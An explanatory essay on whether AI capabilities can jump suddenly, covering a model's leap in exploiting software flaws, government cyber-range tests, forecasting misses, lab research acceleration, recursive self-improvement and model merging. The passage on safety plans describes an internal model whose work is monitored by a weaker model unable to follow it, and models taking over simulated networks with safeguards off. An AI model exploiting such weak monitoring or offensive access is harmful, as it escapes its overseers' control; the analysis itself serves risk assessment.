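In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one of Anthropic's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

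According to Anthropic, engineers were deliberately making the model better at programming and did not intend it to gain this ability. The ability was not a strange one for such a model to have, since someone who can find and repair a flaw knows most of what an attacker needs. The size of the improvement was much harder to foresee than the improvement itself.

How far Mythos Preview stood above trend depends on the comparison. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. External estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter noted that the second estimate converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the estimates are less independent than they appear. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic had been behind its competitors, so a model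 that was on trend for the industry could still be a large advance for the company.

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. He also considered that the model might have learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI might be speeding up Anthropic's research. Either would imply further acceleration. Mythos Preview's loss doesn't show a break from the earlier trend. At the average rate of improvement between Claude 1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, Anthropic would have reached a loss of 0.250 in mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview.

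In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that the model was an important step towards general intelligence. METR estimated its time horizon at about 16 hours, but that estimate covers only software tasks and requires the model to succeed only half the time. Marcus suspects that much of the improvement came from tools such as code interpreters, which suit subjects where a computer can check the answer. These are good reasons not to infer a leap in general ability, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because attackers can often try again after a failure and lose little.

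In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's index and thought it fitted a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could support a single jump with no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule that out. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the units are partly a convention, because the distances between scores on such an index come from the assumptions of the statistical model behind it.

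The tests also become less precise for the most capable models. METR's 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks available. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Without tasks that a model reliably fails, testers can show that it is better than the last one but not how much better.

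### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' cyber abilities on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. By 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest range, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both models succeeded without help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

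The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them more initial access than intended. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If its loss was close to the 0.819 of Microsoft's model, as Microsoft's comparison implies, then the later model, which succeeded every time, had a loss about 0.06 lower.

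Taking over a network requires many steps in sequence, so a pass-or-fail result can exaggerate the change in the underlying skill, as with the combination lock. Testers can see a model approaching success by counting the steps it completes before it gets stuck, but only if they build the difficult range early enough to test models that still fail on it. The institute did so here, so the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are on record.

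### How forecasters have done

In October 2026, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own and those of superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
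| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

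The last forecast, from a survey in December 2024, was wrong by almost three decades. In September 2026, AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

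Todd identifies two other mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that had begun the year before would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low benchmark scores, where a rise of a few points can reflect a large gain in ability. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with the discrimination parameter set to 1, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent reflects a gain in ability of 0.71 units, close to the 0.81 for a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. A rise from 10 to 12 per cent reflects a gain of only 0.20.

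Some forecasts were too optimistic, and others were close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had also been slightly too optimistic. Something they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey of forecasts for 2025 was close on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a test of cyber skills, on which models did 20 percentage points better than forecast.

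Participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus made similar errors. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other measures, such as the growth of computing power. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than models' ability to do useful work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

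The five misses in the table are not independent, because anyone who did not expect progress to speed up would have guessed too low on most of these questions. They are also mostly errors of timing, since someone had thought of each achievement clearly enough to write a question about it. A forecasting tournament can't show how often models gain abilities that nobody thought to ask about, which is the case Pachocki worries about below 0.70.

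### Abilities that people find after release

A developer can test a finished model carefully and still miss something it can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). The model's weights were the same in both cases. Anyone who had tested it only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it was bad at these problems.

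In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues studied ways to improve a model after its original training, through prompting methods, tools, supporting software and light additional training. Most of these techniques improved results on the relevant benchmark more than using five times as much training compute would have, and some improved them more than using 20 times as much. They typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

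A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers can raise that bound by trying many prompts, supplying good tools and training the model briefly on the task, but they cannot try a technique that nobody has invented. This matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot take them back if someone finds a dangerous use a year later.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is a larger but less clear example of the same problem. Their nearly equal losses suggest base models of similar strength, but the reinforcement learning that separates them was extensive and probably created some new ability as well as drawing out existing ones. 机器之心 reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores on Anthropic's index rise from 130 to 140.5 although all three have a loss of 0.279.

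### Safety plans that assume gradual progress

Developers cannot list a future model's abilities, so their safety plans depend on the next model being only somewhat better than the last. Google DeepMind states this assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not jump far ahead when the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and researchers' effort, increase gradually. If this holds, researchers can test a safety method on present models, find where it starts to fail and fix it before the stakes rise.

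The assumption rests partly on the rarity of large discontinuities in the history of technology and on the fairly smooth improvement of average benchmark scores with computing power. Both support it for general capability, which is what the plan claims. They provide little evidence about a single dangerous skill, as Owen's errors of 18 points on individual tasks show. The assumption also relates progress to inputs such as research effort, not to time. If AI systems did most of the research, effort could multiply within months, and capability could rise extremely fast without violating the assumption.

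AI companies set a threshold at which an ability becomes dangerous and design tests that should give a warning before a model reaches it. They aim to repeat these tests often enough that no model can pass from safe to dangerous between them. They measured the interval in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. In late 2023, OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase that year, with a safety buffer of about sixfold. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. The companies have since revised these policies.

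The estimates for algorithms and computing power imply growth of about 11.6-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold increase took three and a half months, a fourfold increase seven and a sixfold increase nine. The switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, more than any of these margins. Some of the policies also required new tests after a few months of post-training, and developers test finished models before release. These tests could have caught such a jump, but the last test before it would have given false reassurance.

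A margin can also be wide enough for average ability but far too narrow for one skill. Mythos Preview's six months of progress on Anthropic's index would roughly have fitted inside a fourfold margin, but in the Firefox test it went from almost never producing a working attack to doing so routinely.

Some laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, which is no better a guide to what a model will be able to do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. Pachocki proposes a limit on loss, which would at least apply before post-training begins. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model. He adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example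 by changing how training ends, or could put their effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, external evaluators working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps with AI research.

If a jump exceeds the margin, the developer already has a model past the danger threshold when the warning comes. The weights may still have only the security that suited the previous model, so thieves could obtain something much more dangerous than the company had planned for. Filters against misuse may not cover the new skill. Staff may have been using the new model internally for weeks, with its work monitored by a weaker model that cannot follow everything it does. Safety experiments on earlier models also become much less informative, because a method that worked on those models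 may depend on a limitation that the new one no longer has. Delaying use gives the company time to address these problems, provided that its tests reveal the ability.

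## Could AI systems that do AI research produce a sudden breakthrough?

If AI systems did AI research, a company could multiply its research effort without hiring anyone. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now usually call this recursive self-improvement, a term they also use for a weaker process in which AI systems help human researchers build the next system.

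Good's argument doesn't cover how long each improvement takes. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow even though the researchers keep getting better.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let m be the factor by which a doubling multiplies research effort, and d the factor by which it raises the effort needed for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes T months, then

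time for the nth doubling = T × (d/m)^(n−1).

Progress speeds up without limit if d is less than m, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if d is greater. The table assumes that T is 12 months and m is 2.

| d | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75 | 3.8 years | Speeds up without limit |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Stays exponential |
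| 2.5 | 12, 15, 18.75 | 33 years | Fades |

In the first case, any number of doublings would take less than 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months in total, so some limit outside the model would have to stop them before the four years were over. But the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, might happen before then, and the last five of those would take less than nine months.

Computing power affects m because researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Suppose research effort equals √(researchers × experiments). Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies effort by only 1.41, so m falls from 2 to 1.41. With d at 1.5, the ratio d/m rises from 0.75 to 1.06, which means each doubling takes 6 per cent longer than the last and progress gradually slows instead of accelerating. Better software might also reduce the computing power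 each experiment needs, which would push m back towards 2. Companies can also buy more chips, but only as fast as factories can make them.

The work that AI cannot do also limits how much it can speed up research. If agents take over 80 per cent of a project and do it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)). Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects tasks that resist automation to take up more of researchers' time, and that it thinks computing power may become scarcer as other bottlenecks ease.

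METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. These predictions depend heavily on quantities like d and m, which are very hard to measure. Researchers can, however, measure whether progress has sped up and how much of the work AI does.

### Anthropic's faster pace

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this judgement on several kinds of evidence,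 including Anthropic's own capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's faster progress. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice its old rate. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

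In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

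METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that each researcher's output had therefore more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. In one common economic formula, for example, output is proportional to code^s, where s is the importance of coding. If s is a third, eight times as much code doubles the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers are twice as productive may not progress twice as fast, because they still have to share its chips.

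The index may exaggerate the speed-up. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's researchers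 were unsure how to interpret what they saw.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to raise the rate of progress again. A single doubling, such as from a tool that makes everyone twice as productive, would not be enough. METR's summary gives some reason to think repeated increases may be happening. METR had seen signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it listed them among the reasons its estimate might be too low. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

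### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about the work its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often they completed real research tasks unaided:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

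Who has the ideas matters more for a sudden breakthrough. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said Codex had identified key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

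So far, OpenAI's overall progress shows much less acceleration than Anthropic's. OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17 per cent more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year, which covers a different period, starting in late 2024. In September, OpenAI had already warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures of activity, such as the amount of code written.

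Google DeepMind found no clear speed-up. In October 2026 it published a safety report on a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The figures appear in an article by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human input. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, a 30 per cent increase that was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to investment and computing power.

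Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of its Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts could both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making the models improve faster than before if the remaining problems are getting harder. The index is also too noisy to rule out a modest acceleration.

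### What made OpenAI's loss fall faster?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in measurements for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because steady growth in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the avoidable loss each year, so the amount removed shrinks. If the avoidable loss is 0.300 and 7 per cent of it disappears each year, the yearly falls are 0.021, 0.020 and 0.018. The faster fall means that OpenAI found better methods, used much more computing power, or both.

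OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automated research, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The timing supports this account. The faster trend began in February 2026, and the work that started it must have begun earlier. Even in March, OpenAI's agents could complete fewer than a quarter of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If automation is now contributing more, its largest effect on loss may be still to come.

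### Many small improvements and a few large ones

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how a sequence of research ideas can produce a large total improvement. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The model has 124 million weights, as many as the smallest GPT-2. The first record was 45 minutes, and by January 2025 the twentieth was just under three. The 19 new records made training 15 times faster, each cutting the time by an average of about 13 per cent.

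The third record introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting the weights during training. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a METR note, describes Muon as a breakthrough, though it cut the training time by only about a fifth, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The twelfth record, which changed how the model attends to earlier text, cut it by about 30 per cent. Deep ideas kept turning up even after dozens of people had worked on this small, well-defined problem. Paired Head Attention, another change to the attention mechanism, came only with record 58.

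People made the early improvements, including Muon, and agents have contributed to later ones. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt in April 2026 to separate people's contributions from those of agents, but the contest is a poor basis for a single figure. An agent may have read an idea in published code or papers instead of discovering it, and the list of records omits failed attempts by people and agents. Methods that help a model this small may not help a large one.

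### Could an avalanche come as soon as 2027?

Pachocki thinks AI could do for pretraining what it has recently done for open problems in mathematics. He points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. An AI system good at finding them could produce an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements", conceivably as soon as 2027.

One weakness of the comparison, which Pachocki partly acknowledges, is that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a proof soon after a model writes it, but researchers have to test a new training method by training models. Some methods, like the transformer, show their full value only at large scale. AI could produce a thousand good ideas in a week, but researchers might then wait months for the chips to test them. AI could ease this problem by choosing experiments better. If one in ten tested ideas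 works instead of one in a hundred, the same chips yield ten times as many advances. But several of OpenAI's researchers told the company that its agents still lack this kind of research taste.

Ramez Naam doubts that AI is as close to automating research as the benchmarks suggest. Using OpenAI's and Google's own data, he estimates that agents complete 80 per cent of real tasks only when those tasks would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine at Google. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR's time horizon give figures 33 to 41 times higher, or roughly six to nine hours. METR had expected some gap, because it times its tasks on generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Naam says the gap is larger than METR expected and is growing.

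His evidence is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run a research programme alone. But measuring agents at an 80 per cent success rate makes them look especially weak. At a success rate of about 50 per cent, OpenAI's agents handle tasks that take a couple of hours, and the share of such tasks they complete doubled in seven months. An avalanche also wouldn't require agents to be reliable at everything. Human researchers can discard a hundred bad suggestions if the next one is valuable, and they can do the routine work that agents get wrong.

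A sudden breakthrough in 2027 is therefore possible, but the published evidence does not suggest that it is the most likely outcome. The case for one would be much stronger if AI systems were already supplying most of the central ideas for new models, or if progress were clearly speeding up from one generation to the next at several companies.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Even the runaway case in the growth model comes with some warning, unlike a leap that interrupts a steady trend. The doublings take 12 months, then nine, then less than seven, so anyone who tracks them can see the acceleration years before it becomes extreme.

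But people can fail to predict an acceleration that is easy to see once it has begun. METR's team had not expected a substantial one at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders also have less information than the companies do. An earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included models the company had not released. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish such figures.

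A sudden breakthrough could still occur during a visible acceleration, because the model describes the overall pace of research, not the size of any one idea. Suppose human researchers would find an idea as important as the transformer once a decade. With ten times the effective research effort, they and their AI systems might find one every year. The transformer produced about as much progress as seven years of other algorithmic improvements. If those improvements came ten times as fast, they would match an equally large gain in only about eight months. The gain would therefore look like a much smaller break in the trend, but developers would have the same new abilities to test and secure, and far less time before the next such idea arrived.

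## What happens when programs or trained models are merged?

Merging here means making one program or one model, rather than linking separate systems that exchange messages but keep their own weights. A chance combination of limited parts would not require an idea, whereas a research breakthrough does, even if an AI system has it. The evidence on merging differs sharply between ordinary programs and trained networks.

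### Why programs joined by chance rarely do anything useful

Two programs can work together only if one produces something the other can use. Their data formats have to match. If one program writes 3 April as 03/04 and the other reads that as 4 March, the combination runs without an error message and gives wrong answers. Their interfaces have to match too, so one program must call the other by the right name and supply the right inputs in the right order. The programmers must also have made compatible assumptions about the state of the computer, such as which files exist and whether another program might change them. If two programs had to match by luck on ten such details, with ten equally likely options for each, the chance of a complete match would be one in ten billion. Even then, the programs would only be able to pass data to each other.

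Unplanned combinations have more effect when programmers build parts for the same system without considering a particular pairing. Software engineers call the result a feature interaction. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes the standard example, which comes from telephone systems. Call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a call that arrives on a busy line, so each works alone but they conflict when used together.

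*Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) describes a more serious case in an e-mail program. One feature encrypts messages, another decrypts them, and a third, developed independently of those two, forwards mail. When an encrypted message arrives, the program decrypts it and forwards it. If the program has no encryption key for the new recipient, it sends the confidential message unencrypted, even though every feature works as intended.

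When features interact, the resulting behaviour is new in the sense that no single feature produces it, but it consists of things the parts could already do, in a sequence nobody wanted. Features typically interact through something they share, such as a variable. A shared variable lets one feature disturb another without giving either a new ability. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) traces examples of such interactions in the Linux operating system.

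Large numbers of parts don't seem to matter much either. Most unwanted interactions involve just two features, and *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) cites earlier work showing that three-way interactions can almost always be detected from a pair. This is evidence against the idea that many harmless programs might hold an ability that appears only when all of them are joined. But the evidence is one-sided, because these researchers were looking for faults and would have been less likely to record a lucky improvement.

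### Averaging and adding trained networks

Neural networks are easier to combine because they are all lists of numbers. If two networks have the same design, with the same layers in the same sizes, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Anyone can then average them:

new weight = λ × weight in A + (1 − λ) × weight in B,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of A goes into the mixture. The result always runs, though it may produce nonsense.

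In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged models that label photographs. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, or adapt it to a task, many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues instead took 58 fine-tuned versions of one large model and added them to an average one at a time, in order of accuracy, keeping each only if the average's accuracy on a separate set of photographs did not fall. The final average combined 14 versions and labelled 90.94 per cent of the test photographs correctly, a record at the time, compared with 90.78 per cent for the best single version. Selection mattered in an experiment with 72 versions of a smaller model. The best version scored 80.38 per cent, the average of all 72 scored 79.97, and an average of five selected versions scored 81.03.

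A soup combines models tuned for the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the weights of the base model from those of each tuned model, which leaves only what the tuning changed. They call this difference a task vector:

task vector = tuned weights − base weights

new weights = base weights + λ × (task vector 1 + task vector 2 + …)

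Here λ is a scaling factor that the researchers chose using separate test data. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after tuning for traffic signs and 0.49 after tuning for satellite images. The changes are +0.03 and −0.01, so the merged weight is 0.52 when λ is 1.

Ilharco and colleagues merged models that had each been trained for one of eight image tasks. Merging two models kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy that each specialist had on its own task, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The merged model could therefore do more than any one specialist, but did each task slightly worse. They also searched 427 public models for ones that would improve a specialist at its own task when merged with it. The best choices raised the average score on four text tests from 78.1 to 78.6.

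The same arithmetic can give a model a skill for which it had no labelled examples. To get a model to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the group started with the task vector for sorting Yelp reviews, added the vector for predicting Amazon text and subtracted the one for predicting Yelp text. A medium-sized model made this way sorted 92.7 per cent of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 90.8 per cent when it had learned only from Yelp reviews and 93.2 per cent when it had learned from labelled Amazon reviews.

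### A merged model that did mathematics in Japanese

This kind of merging may turn a model that can write code and one that speaks Japanese into one that codes in Japanese, according to the overview *Model Merging* (2026). The best-known experiment, described in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), did something similar with mathematics. It started with a Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all tuned from the same base, Mistral 7B.

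The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to choose how much of each parent model to include. It tested each merged model on 1,069 maths problems translated into Japanese and used the better combinations to propose new ones. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the best model on 250 other problems. They counted an answer only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Problems solved |
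|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First mathematics parent (WizardMath) | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics parent (Abel) | 30.0% |
| Merges by three standard recipes, without a search | 0.0%, 4.4% and 35.2% |
| Best result from training a parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |
| The same merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2% |

The gain of 25 percentage points over the best parent is very large, but it came mostly from removing a language barrier. WizardMath already had the mathematical ability, as it solved 83.2 per cent of problems from the English test on which the Japanese one is based. Akiba and colleagues examined a similar merge of larger models and found that the mathematics parent had sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, and had sometimes misunderstood the Japanese.

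The merged models also solved some problems that none of the three parents could, and they answered questions that needed both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture. The model that scored 52.0 reached 70.5 on a set of general Japanese tests, compared with 66.1 for the best parent. About half of that improvement came from a maths test within the set. The rest was unintended, since the search had rewarded only mathematics.

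### Why the models need a common base

Merging usually fails for models trained separately, even if they have the same design and do the same job. The order of a layer's hidden units, its internal processing units, doesn't affect what the network computes, so swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the result exactly the same.

Suppose network A, a tiny network with two units, outputs a positive number for red images and a negative number for blue images. Network B does the same job, but its two units are in the opposite order.

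| Network | Unit 1 responds to | Unit 1's effect on the output | Unit 2 responds to | Unit 2's effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | +1 | Blue | −1 |
| B | Blue | −1 | Red | +1 |
| Average | Half red, half blue | 0 | Half red, half blue | 0 |

A and B are both perfect, but their average outputs zero for every image. A layer with 512 units has 512 × 511 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, so two separate training runs have essentially no chance of arriving at the same one.

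Models tuned from the same base avoid the problem because their units already have their roles when tuning begins, and tuning changes the weights only slightly. The roles seem to become fixed quite early in training. Wortsman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two networks started with identical random weights but saw their training photographs in a different order. Averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the networks shared the first part of their training and separated later, averaging them did not reduce accuracy.

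Researchers can partly repair the mismatch. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, find which unit in B does the job of each unit in A, either by comparing how the units respond to the same examples or by comparing their weights. They then reorder B to match A, which leaves B's behaviour unchanged, and average the two. They measured success by the loss barrier:

barrier = highest loss on the path from A to B − (loss of A + loss of B) / 2,

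where the path consists of all the mixtures between the two networks. On small image sets the barrier fell to zero, provided the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell by 67 per cent, so a substantial barrier remained.

Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on different parts of a set of photographs, each made up mostly of categories that were scarce in the other. After alignment, the merged network had a lower loss than either parent, though not higher accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the photographs. Merging more than two networks is harder still. The original method aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network, and proposes merging the networks in pairs instead, like a knockout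 tournament. Neither method works for networks of different sizes, whose units cannot be matched one to one, so nobody could simply average two companies' leading models.

### Failures with a common base

Merging can fail even when the models share a base. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) drew 25 random groups of eight tuned models from a public collection and merged each group. Only one merged model stayed within 10 per cent of the originals' performance. In two thirds of the groups, at least one skill lost more than 30 per cent. When they merged their own tuned versions of one 14-billion-weight model, the score on a language test fell from 84.5 per cent to 12.7, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between its two possible answers.

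Changing the merging method made little difference. The failures depended mainly on the combination of tasks, and were most common when the parents' internal representations of the same text were very different. Simple conflicts between weights, such as one parent raising a weight that another lowered, predicted the failures poorly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends comparing the parents' internal representations before merging them.

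Results look better when researchers ask only for a slightly stronger general model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and 12 public tuned versions of each. They merged random groups and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic worked best:

| Number of tuned models | Share better than the base | Average change (points) |
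|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
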